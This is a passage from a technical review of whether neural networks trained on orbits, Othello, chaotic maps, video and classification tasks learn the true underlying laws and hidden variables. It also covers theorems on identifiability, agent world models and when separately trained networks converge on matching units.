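Even so, the two contexts clearly differ, in a way that matters for how difficulty relates to interpretability. The long-context network seems to have an interpretable mechanism that is not the force law. "Fit an ellipse and follow it" is easy to understand, and it implies that the network should fail when, for example, a passing star disturbs the orbit. Researchers who looked only for forces might have concluded that the network was a jumble of rules of thumb.

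The network with the lower error represented the force less accurately, so choosing between the two by test error would select the one further from Newton's law. The network given two positions had less information, which in one sense made its task harder, but its orbits were no more varied and the rule it needed was simple. The shorter context helped because it ruled out the rival solution.

Building in assumptions about physics can have a similar effect. In a 2023 study that Vafa and colleagues mention, Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design, and the network recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

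Later tests with bins gave similar results. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers on 100,000 orbits and fine-tuned them on 25 force values per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force by the cosine of its angle to the true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.337. The best variant predicted positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective about how its representation changes as the planet moves. It averaged 0.544, which is still poor given that the true force always points at the star. Each figure comes from a single training run.

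Here too, lower error did not mean greater physical consistency. The variant with the lowest position error had about a third of the error of a similar network without its extra component, but its orbits were worse at conserving angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit. Even the tests with several planets combined independent orbits, so they do not show what a network would learn from planets that noticeably pull on one another. Training on such planets would be the most direct way to make the orbit task harder, because the ellipse method would stop working.

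### Board games: learning which moves are legal

Vafa and colleagues found a related problem in two tasks with a finite number of states. In the simpler one, a marker moves along a line of up to five squares. The network reads a list of moves (left, right or stay) and has to predict a legal next move. On a five-square line, the marker cannot move left from square 1 or right from square 5, but every move is legal from squares 2, 3 and 4.

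The ideal prediction is therefore the same on all three middle squares, so a network can make it without telling them apart. The network needs the exact square later, because one step left from square 2 leads to the edge and one step left from square 3 does not. A transformer can work out the square again at every step from the full list of moves, but a recurrent network has only its stored activity, so it has to keep track of the square. This may be why recurrent networks did better on the inductive bias probe, which tests whether a model generalises by state. The transformer scored 0.483 out of 1 for respecting states, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.782.

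All the networks predicted legal moves 100% of the time, so their accuracy did not show this difference. Their scores on the probe also fell as the researchers lengthened the line from two squares to five. The added states made the task slightly harder, but the networks did not learn the states better.

The second task was Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if the new disc and another disc of the same player enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Many different boards allow the same moves, because a disc that is not part of any such line can change colour without affecting what is legal. Predicting the next legal move therefore requires knowing only the parts of the board that matter for that move.

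After training on 20 million games, the transformer ranked a legal move first 99.9% of the time. On the inductive bias probe, it scored 0.703 for respecting states and 0.624 for distinguishing them, while an untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843. By this test, training did not bring it any closer to generalising based on the state of the board.

The researchers then checked whether the networks grouped boards by their legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing two different boards was 0.625 when their legal moves differed and 0.458 when their legal moves were the same, so it was more likely to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. All five types of network they tested showed this gap, both in Othello and on the line of squares. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, they often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves.

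### Why earlier studies found a board inside the network

These results seem to contradict well-known 2023 work on a transformer called Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network had 25 million weights and that over 99% of its moves were legal. Li and colleagues found that probes could recover the board position from the network's internal activity. They also edited this internal board, for example by changing the colour of one disc, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

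Their probes were non-linear, so the probes themselves might have been computing the board state. Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved this later in 2023 by showing that a linear probe is enough if it is trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Editing the model's representation of the board along these linear directions also changed the predicted moves.

The earlier studies had evidence from both probes and interventions. Vafa and colleagues' own data also suggest that their trained transformer contained information about much of the board. When they fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training. The answer depends on every disc, including those that do not affect the legal moves. The low scores on the inductive bias probe also come from a narrow set of positions,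 210 openings of ten moves each.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how both sets of results can be right. They separated the squares that affect the current legal moves from those that do not, and traced where the training signal for each comes from. The signal reaches a transformer's representation of a square by several routes:

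- The error on the next move improves the representation of squares that matter for that move. For the other squares, this influence was indistinguishable from zero.
- The errors on later moves also have an influence, because the network draws on its earlier activity when it predicts them. A square that doesn't matter now may matter in five moves.
- A transformer uses the same weights at every point in the sequence. A circuit that has learned to track a square when it matters also runs when it doesn't.

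The later moves and the shared weights helped the network learn even the squares that were irrelevant at the time. It therefore learned the whole board to some extent, but linear probes read the relevant squares more accurately in every layer. This means that a test for any representation of the board will find one, even though comparing boards with the same legal moves will reveal its weakest parts.

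Othello also shows that a task can require more than it seems to. A network that had to predict only one move from each game would gain little by representing squares irrelevant to that move, but when it has to predict every move, representing those squares helps a little with many of the predictions.

### Harder dynamics: chaos and video

Studies from 2026 on more complex systems, however, show that networks can learn rules that hold far outside their training data, even when the training objective includes no physics. Low prediction error is still a poor guide to whether a network has learned such rules.

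The clearest example is about chaos. The logistic map is a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next one:

x_next = r·x·(1 − x)

The logistic map repeatedly replaces a number x with rx(1 − x). When r is between 2 and 3, the sequence settles on a single value. At r = 3.2, it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. As r increases further, the cycle doubles to 4 values, then 8, and so on until the sequence becomes chaotic. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trained transformers with only 8,304 weights on values of r from 2 to 3, where no doubling occurs, then fed their predictions back in as inputs for values of r up to 4. The transformers reproduced the doublings up to a cycle of 128 values. The gaps between successive doublings shrank by a factor of 4.6687. In the true system, this factor approaches the Feigenbaum constant, about 4.6692.

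The training data came from the easy part of the system, so the networks did not need to see hard behaviour in training to find the rule here. The set-up probably made the rule easier to find. The networks received r as an input, and in the main tests they saw only the current value of x, so they had no long history to fit a curve to. Each training sequence started from a random x and included its early steps, so the networks saw how the rule works across the whole range. When the researchers shuffled the values of r among the training sequences, the doublings disappeared.

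The method also worked on the Lorenz system, in which three variables influence one another. The networks were trained only on sequences that settled. They correctly predicted whether the system would settle for 593 of 625 combinations of its parameters, and they produced realistic chaos where it would not settle.

Even in this success, prediction error was a misleading guide to long-run behaviour. Between 6,000 and 10,000 training steps on the logistic map, the error one step ahead fell by more than three quarters for unfamiliar values of r. Over the same period, the distance between the long-run distribution of predicted values and the correct one nearly tripled. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports a related effect, in which longer contexts reduced the error on familiar systems but the error on unfamiliar ones soon stopped improving.

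Video models have a harder task because they must work out positions and velocities from pixels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video generators to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They tested whether the models had learned the law that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing. A 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing. This effect was barely visible in the training videos, where it accounted for 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

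Five of the six models reproduced it when they were first shown two seconds of motion, but only one did so from a single frame. A lamp at 60° looks the same in a still picture whether it is at rest or moving, and some models left it hanging at that angle. The same models predicted the swing correctly once they had seen the lamp move. A model can therefore make a wrong prediction because it failed to work out the starting state, even if it has learned the law. This is a reason for caution about any test that infers a missing law from bad outputs, including the force test on orbits.

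Li and colleagues also trained two smaller models from scratch on the same videos. On familiar types of cases, their error was about half that of the best adapted generator, and they too learned the pendulum effect when given two seconds of motion. But when the pendulum's length was outside the training range, they extrapolated correctly in 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while the generator did so in all 36. When shown three lamps, the smaller models merged them into one. The adapted generator had previously learned from a much wider range of videos, which may explain the difference, but it was also larger.

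The results extended to a double pendulum, whose two parts pull on each other, but not to every kind of motion. When a rocking block hit the floor, the predicted loss of speed was only 31% of the true loss. All of these tests concern the motion shown in the videos, and Li and colleagues count a law as learned if that motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model.

Other studies have examined networks' internal activity. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that probes could read speed and acceleration from the earliest layers of video models, but the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through. Such findings need controls, as Bao (2026) showed in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, using videos of a frictionless pendulum, whose energy stays constant. Bao searched the activity of three trained networks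 for any quantity that stays constant during a swing but differs between swings, without giving the search a definition of energy. The quantities Bao found correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. In six untrained networks, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, so a high correlation alone would have been weak evidence of learning.

Two further checks make Bao's result more convincing. First, networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy, contained no constant quantity of this kind. Second, when the networks trained without friction ran on their own predictions, the quantity slowly drifted. Pushing it back towards its starting value reduced the prediction error by about 3% in all three networks. Most random corrections increased the error, although in one network a few reduced it more than this correction did. These networks had learned something close to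 the conservation of energy, but their predictions gradually departed from it.

Video models still perform poorly on hidden physical properties. *What-If World* (2026) tested how well they respond to changes in a scene, such as a stronger push or a heavier object. The models scored 40.4% on changes in force, which usually produce obvious changes in speed, and 14.2% on changes in friction. They scored lowest, 7.4%, on changes in mass, where a light object and a heavy one can look identical in the first frame.

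## Theory: when low error leaves the mechanism open, and when many tasks settle it

The simulated orbits fitted Kepler's laws and Newton's equally well, so low error could not show which a network had learned. The same problem arises far more generally, but theorists have found conditions that remove it, most of which require many tasks, many classes or long sequences of goals.

### Many sets of hidden variables fit the same data

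Suppose that hidden variables z produce the observations x through a fixed function, x = ψ(z), and that a network receives only x. The hidden variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from simple changes such as reordering.

Without further assumptions, there is always more than one answer. Zhang and colleagues start from a known lemma about this. For any d continuous hidden variables, some reversible transformation turns them into d independent variables that each follow the standard bell curve. This gives a recipe for false hidden variables that fit as well as the true ones:

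1. Replace the first variable with its percentile. Replace the second with its percentile among cases that share the same first value, and so on. The results are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, however the original variables were related. Then stretch each one into a bell curve.
2. Rotate the result. A cloud of independent bell-curve variables is perfectly round, so a rotation does not change its distribution.
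3. Undo step 1. The new variables have the same distribution as the true ones, but each is now a mixture of several of them.

For example, let u be an object's size and v its brightness, both scaled to follow a bell curve. A 45° rotation turns them into (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. A generating process that starts from these two mixtures, with ψ adjusted to match, produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. So no collection of pictures can show that size and brightness are the real variables. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* makes the general point that without identifiability, even infinite data and computation cannot guarantee that a representation matches the truth.

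Some weaker conclusions are still possible. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) assume only that ψ is smooth and reversible, and that the learner is biased toward hidden variables that each affect few observations. They prove that the learner can then separate the hidden variables that affect both of two groups of observations from those that affect only one. For example, if one group of instruments responds to temperature and pressure, and another to temperature and humidity, the learner can separate all three variables. But two hidden variables that always affect the same instruments may remain mixed.

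### One task favours the direct solution

The lemma treats all solutions that fit the data as equal, but trained networks tend to learn simple functions. Zhang and colleagues ask whether this inductive bias is enough to identify the true hidden variables.

They again measure complexity by polynomial degree, with all variables written as +1 or −1. The degree of a function with several outputs is the sum of its outputs' degrees. They then compare two ways to solve a task:

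- A flat solution computes the answer directly from x. Its cost is its degree.
- A hierarchical solution first computes a representation Φ, made up of d variables, and then applies a function g to it. Its cost is the degree of Φ plus the degree of g.

Zhang and colleagues assume a low-degree bias, which means that the learner ends up with the cheapest solution that makes no errors.

For a single task, they prove that the flat solution never has a higher degree than the hierarchical one. Each term of g multiplies some of Φ's outputs together, and the degree of a product is at most the sum of the degrees of its factors. Multiplying everything out therefore gives a flat solution whose degree is no higher than that of Φ alone, whereas the hierarchical solution's degree also includes that of g. With only one task, then, a bias toward low degree does not favor learning the hidden variables.

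When several tasks use the same Φ, its total degree needs to be counted only once. Suppose there are three hidden variables, and the network receives only x1 = z1, x2 = z1·z2 and x3 = z2·z3. Φ recovers the hidden variables as z1 = x1, z2 = x1·x2 and z3 = x1·x2·x3, with a total degree of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Each task is to output a different weighted sum of the hidden variables, such as z1 + 2·z2 + 3·z3. This sum has degree 3 in x but only degree 1 in the hidden variables.

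| Number of tasks | Cost of flat solutions | Cost with shared hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 6 + 10 = 16 |

From the fourth task on, the shared representation is cheaper.

In general, a task's saving is the degree of its flat solution minus the degree of g. Zhang and colleagues prove that the shared representation gives a lower sum of degrees whenever the savings of all tasks add up to more than d². The representation itself adds at most d² to the sum, since it has d outputs and none needs a degree above d. With d = 10 and a saving of 5 per task, the guarantee requires at least 21 tasks, because 20 tasks save exactly 100. Fewer may be enough in practice. For example, if the degrees of the ten hidden variables add up to only 30, seven tasks are sufficient.

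A saving can also be negative. In the example above, the task "output z2·z3" has degree 2 when computed from the hidden variables but degree 1 when computed directly, because the answer is x3. Zhang and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which knowing what an image shows makes it easier to answer questions about its content but may make it harder to predict the brightness of one pixel. For the same reason, they expect a network to learn little from reproducing its whole input, which it can do by copying, and more from filling in hidden parts of an image.

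### Simple tasks determine which variables win

A shared representation could still consist of the wrong variables, such as the mixtures of size and brightness, and adding tasks does not always prevent this. Suppose each task is chosen at random from all possible functions, with every function equally likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the number of tasks grows, all representations that keep the necessary information make the tasks equally complex on average, because each one simplifies some tasks and complicates others.

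The true hidden variables are favored if tasks that are simple in terms of them come up more often. In Zhang and colleagues' main theorem, each task is generated by first picking a maximum degree between 1 and d, where every degree has some chance of being picked, and then picking a random function of the true variables with at most that degree. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the simplest solution recovers all the hidden variables exactly, except for their order and signs.

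The proof needs a few tasks of degree 1, which are close to predicting the hidden variables themselves. This is a strong requirement, although the share of such tasks needed becomes extremely small as d grows. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the requirement is often unnecessary.

These theorems support the idea that many tasks push a network towards the generating process, but not the idea that more complex functions do. Useful tasks are hard to solve from the raw input but easy to solve from the true variables. A task that still has the maximum degree d when written in the true variables is no simpler in that form.

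Recovering the variables also helps with unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues consider training data in which at most a few hidden variables are −1 at once, and test data that include every combination. For some tasks of high degree, the simplest flat solution fits the training data perfectly but has a mean squared error above 1 on the test data, which is worse than the error of exactly 1 from always answering 0. A solution based on the recovered variables has no error on the test data.

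### The architecture has to suit the task

All of this assumes that a network can easily represent functions of low degree. Whether that is true depends on the architecture. A ReLU network builds functions from straight pieces. It can approximate x² closely within the training range with many pieces, but its output continues in a straight line outside that range.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the recovery theorem still holds if an architecture's building blocks preserve the degrees of functions. With some other building blocks, the simplest representation is a scrambled version of the true variables, even with infinitely many tasks.

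As a remedy, they replaced half of the ReLU units in each layer with units that either pass on their input unchanged or square it. The new networks were much better at continuing quadratic and cubic curves beyond the training range. A transformer with a similar change predicted thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes better than an ordinary transformer, although both had reached almost zero training error. A thrown object follows a parabola, so the squaring units give the network a considerable hint. But the experiment shows that changing the architecture can improve what a network learns from the same task and data.

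### What success at long goals implies

Tasks can also be an agent's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent can be good at a wide range of multi-step goals only if its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. If it takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal can consist of several sub-goals to achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. An agent with failure rate δ has, for every goal up to depth n, a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

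The proof works out P from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and that an observer wants to find this number by watching the agent. The observer offers a choice between two goals:

- The door opens at most k times in the next ten presses.
- The door opens more than k times in the next ten presses.

The agent has to start with a different action for each goal, so its first move reveals which one it is pursuing. An optimal agent picks the more likely goal. When k is 6, that is "more than 6", which is 65% likely. When k is 7, it is "at most 7", which is 62% likely. The observer sees the agent switch goals between k = 6 and k = 7 and concludes that P is about 0.7.

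For agents that are not optimal, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

The table shows the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Deeper goals and lower failure rates both require a more accurate model. Even an agent that performs far below optimal must have an accurate model if it maintains that level on very deep goals. But its model may be uninformative about rare events, because an error of 0.02 is large compared with a probability of 0.01.

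For one-step goals, n is 1 and the formula gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no formula could give one, because an agent can be optimal for every goal about the very next state without its choices limiting P at all. For example, an agent would prefer the same button whether the two buttons' chances of opening the door were 90% and 10% or 2% and 1%. Repeated presses are informative because the observer can compare the probability with a known number, such as 6 out of 10.

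A narrow objective has a similar effect over longer periods. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* notes that the behaviour of agents optimal for a single reward does not contain full information about the environment.

Real agents rarely have a low failure rate on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that violate this assumption. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered model. Even so, the model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

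Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that the assumption has to fail eventually for a large class of agents. If an agent's action depends only on the goal and the current state, and the agent is not optimal, it will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore ask what an agent knows about one transition at a time. For a failure rate below 0.5 on goals that test one particular transition, they prove that

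|P̂ − P| ≤ [1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)] / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, n = 20 and δ = 0.05, this limits the error to 0.04, compared with 0.17 under the earlier formula. An agent can therefore have an accurate model of the parts of its environment it handles well and a poor model of the rest. However, the procedure for certifying a transition needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it cannot certify that an agent knows something the tester does not.

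The original theorem also requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both requirements for failure rates below 0.5. But Cifuentes points out that the result for partly hidden environments is less impressive than it sounds. The goals have no time limit, so the agent only has to know which goal is more likely, and after its first move it can do as well as possible by moving at random. The goals also refer to the true state of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden dynamics.

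None of these results shows how the agent stores its knowledge. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. In principle, an agent could look up its first move for each pair of goals in a huge table. An observer could still calculate the probabilities from its choices, but would find nothing inside the agent that resembles a simulation of the environment.

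### Recovering hidden variables through classification

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that, under certain conditions, learning to sort inputs into classes is enough to recover the hidden variables up to a linear map, even though the task seems to require much less than a model of the environment. Each true variable is then a weighted sum of the network's internal activities, which is the relationship a linear probe is used to find.

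In their setting, the hidden variables of each example form a point z on a sphere in d dimensions. The examples of each class c cluster around a centre v_c on the sphere, with a density proportional to exp(κ·v_c·z), so a larger κ means a tighter cluster. A continuous one-to-one function maps z to the input x. The network computes a representation f(x), and a final linear layer with weights w_c for each class turns this into class probabilities.

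Training minimises cross-entropy, an error measure that is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. If they are equal, so are the logarithms of their ratios. For any two equally common classes a and b, this gives

(w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, so each pair of classes gives a linear equation relating f(x) along one direction to z. With enough different directions, these equations determine all of f(x) as a linear function of z.

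The variety of classes matters because two classes give only one direction, so a network can separate them without representing anything else about z. Covering d dimensions requires at least d + 1 classes whose centres do not all lie in the same flat slice of the space. Three hidden variables, for instance, require at least four classes whose centres are not all in one plane.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with known hidden variables. They measured how well a linear map could recover these variables from the trained network:

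| Dimensions | Classes | Tightness κ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.972 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 0.655 |

Adding classes improved recovery at first and then made no difference. Recovery was worse with 20 dimensions, although 100 classes should in theory be more than enough. It was worst when the clusters were very tight, even though tight clusters make the classes easier to tell apart. At least here, the easier task led to a worse representation, although the theorem's conditions held in both cases.

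They then trained networks to classify objects in artificial images and photographs of a robotic arm, and looked in the networks for properties that were not part of the task. In one set of artificial images, the correlation between an object's true size and the best linear prediction was 0.21 from the raw pixels and 0.99 from a trained convolutional network. In the photographs, the correlation for horizontal position rose from 0.14 to 0.83. On everyday photographs, linear classifiers could also detect most of the properties that people had labelled, such as unusual poses, but they could detect some, including brightness, from an untrained network or the raw pixels too. The labels are also probably not the true hidden variables, so the everyday photographs are weaker evidence than the simulations.

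Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, extend the theorem and show how it depends on the network's width. They count the independent directions in the hidden variables that affect the class probabilities. If the representation has at least this many dimensions, the best network recovers those directions up to a linear map, but training does not constrain the rest of the representation. If the representation has fewer dimensions, the best one is generally a non-linear distortion of the hidden variables. In simulations with eight relevant directions, non-linear encoders beat linear ones at widths of two, four and six, and both were almost perfect at eight and ten.

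More varied classes therefore increase the number of directions that a sufficiently wide network has to recover, but they can also exceed the capacity of a narrow network.

Even perfect recovery up to a linear map does not make single units readable, because each unit may respond to a mixture of hidden variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit will match exactly one variable under stricter conditions. These include that the hidden variables and the units' activities are never negative, that the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, and that training favours low activity. In their simulations, every version recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map, but units matched single variables only when both the data and the units were non-negative.

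When few hidden variables are active at once, a separate algorithm can sometimes unmix them after training. The variables it recovered correlated at about 0.86 with the true ones when only one was active at a time, and much less strongly when more were active.

The classification theorem also applies to some agents that learn without rewards. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that practise many skills while a network learns to predict, from two consecutive observations, which skill the agent is using. The skills serve as the classes. If they are diverse enough, the network recovers the changes in the environment's hidden state up to a linear map. Completely random behaviour doesn't help, since it looks the same whichever skill the agent is assigned. Some of the paper's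 empirical checks of its assumptions are indirect. For example, it assumes a particular distribution for changes in the true state, but supports this with measurements of the learned features.

### How well real training meets these conditions

The theorems about low degree and classification describe networks that have reached the best possible solution, but real training only gets close to it. A related theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) likewise relates two models' representations only if the models assign exactly equal probabilities.

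A network's loss can be close to the minimum even when its representation is wrong. Suppose there are two classes and the true log-ratio of their probabilities is 20, but the network's is 10. Its representation is wrong by a factor of two in that direction, yet its cross-entropy on the example is less than 0.0001 above the minimum, so training does little to correct the error. This may partly explain the poor recovery for very tight clusters, where many examples are this clear-cut.

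The theorems about hidden variables also assume that the input contains all the information about those variables. Orbits do not meet this condition, because a small planet's path contains almost no information about its mass. The orbit data covered ten million solar systems but only one kind of task, and in that case Zhang and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect a network to learn the hidden variables.

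Language models come closer to having many tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that predicting the next word amounts to many different prediction tasks. But their theorem assumes that tasks are chosen independently at random and favour simple functions of the true variables. Nobody can check this for ordinary text, because nobody has a list of the true variables behind it. The low-degree bias is also an idealisation. Earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite found such a bias in several types of network, but did not show that training minimises the total degree of a representation and everything built on it.

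The assumptions about geometry are sometimes clearly false. An object's orientation, for example, returns to its starting point after a full turn, so it does not fit the sphere in the classification theorem. Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers can rarely verify such assumptions and that most guarantees fail if the assumptions are even slightly wrong. But a network can still recover the variables without a guarantee. When Reizinger, Bizeul and their co-authors replaced the assumed clusters with normally distributed ones, R² was still 0.996. With Laplace-distributed clusters, it fell to 0.854.

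Even if every assumption holds, the theorems leave a larger gap, because they cover which variables a network represents or what its behaviour implies, but not how it computes those variables. In the example with three hidden variables, a network could compute z3 by multiplying x1, x2 and x3, or by storing the answer for each of the eight possible inputs. These are different mechanisms, but both give the same representation and polynomial degree.

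## Theory and tests: whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

If a hard task has few solutions, networks trained on it separately should end up alike, and working out the mechanism of one should teach a researcher something about the rest. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, called this the contravariance principle: a harder task has fewer solutions, and any two of them are likely to be more alike.

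Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why convolutional networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories can predict the activity of cells in the visual cortex of monkeys, even though the networks were not trained on brain recordings. They argue that recognising objects is so demanding that evolution and training arrived at similar solutions. A much wider range of networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background.

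By their definition, task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. This makes half of the principle a tautology, as they acknowledge. For example, every network that outputs both AND and XOR also solves XOR, so the pair of tasks cannot have more solutions than XOR alone. But the definition cannot rank most tasks. Some networks solve XOR but not AND, and others solve AND but not XOR, so neither task is harder than the other.

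Even if harder tasks leave fewer solutions, those solutions are not necessarily more similar to each other. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie at positions 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on a line. The average distance between two of them is 4.4. If a harder task rules out the middle three, the remaining two are 10 apart. Cao and Yamins present their principle as a heuristic that can fail. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted that a more complex task could leave either fewer or more solutions, because it constrains a network more but may also allow more algorithms.

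### From linear agreement to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems about two networks, A and B, that solve the same task. The theorems compare the weighted sums that the units in a layer compute before applying the non-linear function.

Two layers, A and B, are weakly aligned if B's sums are a linear function of A's on every input, up to added constants and with no information lost. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own partner in B with the same sum, up to a constant factor. For example, suppose A's two units have the sums p and q, and B's have p + q and p − q. These layers are weakly aligned, because adding or subtracting B's sums gives 2p or 2q, but not strongly aligned, because neither of B's sums is a multiple of p or q.

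Such a mismatch between units has consequences in the next layer. The table shows what the units pass on after ReLU when q stays at 1 and p rises:

| p | A: ReLU(p) | A: ReLU(q) | B: ReLU(p + q) | B: ReLU(p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

B's outputs change linearly with p, but ReLU(p) stays at 0 until p = 0 and then rises. If A's next layer receives ReLU(p), the slope of its sums changes at p = 0. The slope of B's sums does not change there, and an invertible linear map cannot remove the change from A's sums, so the next layers are not weakly aligned.

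Yamins and Nayebi prove this in general. If networks A and B are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every used unit in A's earlier layer has a partner in B. A unit is used if its bend reaches the next layer.

Difficulty enters through m, the number of used units that the task requires. Any solution has at least m of them, so in a layer of d units

share of matched units ≥ m / d

With a width of 100, if a task requires 80 units, at least 80% of the units must match. If it requires only 5, the other 95 may or may not match, so the guaranteed minimum is 5%.

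This supports the principle less than it seems to, because the theorem covers every unit that A uses, whether or not the task requires that unit. If A uses all 100 units on the easy task, all 100 have partners, as long as both layers are weakly aligned. Difficulty raises the guaranteed minimum share of units with partners, but the actual share could be just as high on an easy task.

The guarantee also depends on the layer's width. A task that requires 5 units guarantees a complete match in a layer of 5, while one that requires 80 guarantees only an 8% match in a layer of 1,000. Cao and Yamins had already suggested using smaller networks as another way to constrain the solutions to a simple task.

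Real networks almost never agree exactly. For approximate agreement, Yamins and Nayebi subtract from the bound a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch. The penalty depends on a constant that they have not calculated for standard architectures, so the bound does not yet give a number for a real pair of networks.

### Zippering

The first theorem assumes linear agreement in two successive layers, which is a large part of what the principle is supposed to explain. The "zippering" theorems assume it in only one late layer and derive the rest by working backwards:

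1. Each sum in the late layer is a weighted total of the previous layer's outputs.
2. The networks agree linearly in the late layer, so a linear map turns A's totals into B's on every input.
3. If neither network has redundant units, the totals can agree in this way only if they consist of the same bent functions, apart from rare coincidences. The units in the previous layer therefore match one to one.
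4. Units that match one to one also agree linearly, so the argument applies again one layer further back.

The name comes from an experiment that Yamins and Nayebi cite, in which Imran Thobani and others compared image classifiers trained from different random weights. Before each layer's non-linear function, the networks' activations were close to linear functions of one another. The relationship was less linear after that function, then became closer to linear again in the next layer's sums.

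Small disagreements can grow as the argument moves back through the network. Let e be the mismatch in the late layer, and suppose that it can grow by a factor of at most L per layer. In a layer of d units that lies k layers further back, the share of units that match with accuracy θ is at least

1 − e²·L^(2k) / [(1 − θ)²·d]

For example, if L is 2 and e²/[(1 − θ)²·d] is 0.0001, the theorem guarantees a match for about 90% of the units five layers back but gives no guarantee seven layers back.

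The assumption that networks agree in a late layer is more plausible for some tasks than for others. Networks that output the same numbers on every input automatically agree in their last layer, but classifiers that choose the same labels may still produce different scores there, since a label depends only on which score is highest.

Yamins and Nayebi call a network minimal if it has no redundant units, and they leave open whether real networks are close to minimal. They suspect m/d is often fairly high in practice, because larger language models keep reaching lower error, which suggests that the models use their extra capacity. This evidence is indirect. Researchers could estimate m by, for example, narrowing a layer and retraining the network. It is also unclear whether training favours the coincidences in step 3. They are rare among all possible weights, but training does not sample weights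 evenly.

In transformers, the theorems about matching units apply inside each block but not to the residual stream, the running total to which the blocks add their outputs. The residual streams of two networks can be linearly related even if no individual coordinates match. Yamins and Nayebi think this explains why a 2025 study of vision transformers found little sign of matching coordinates.

### When capacity exceeds the task

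In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) tested how much redundancy appears when a network is larger than its task requires. They trained "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, whose width sets the complexity of the task. They then found the combinations of weight changes that most affect a student's outputs and counted how many they had to keep to recover its performance.

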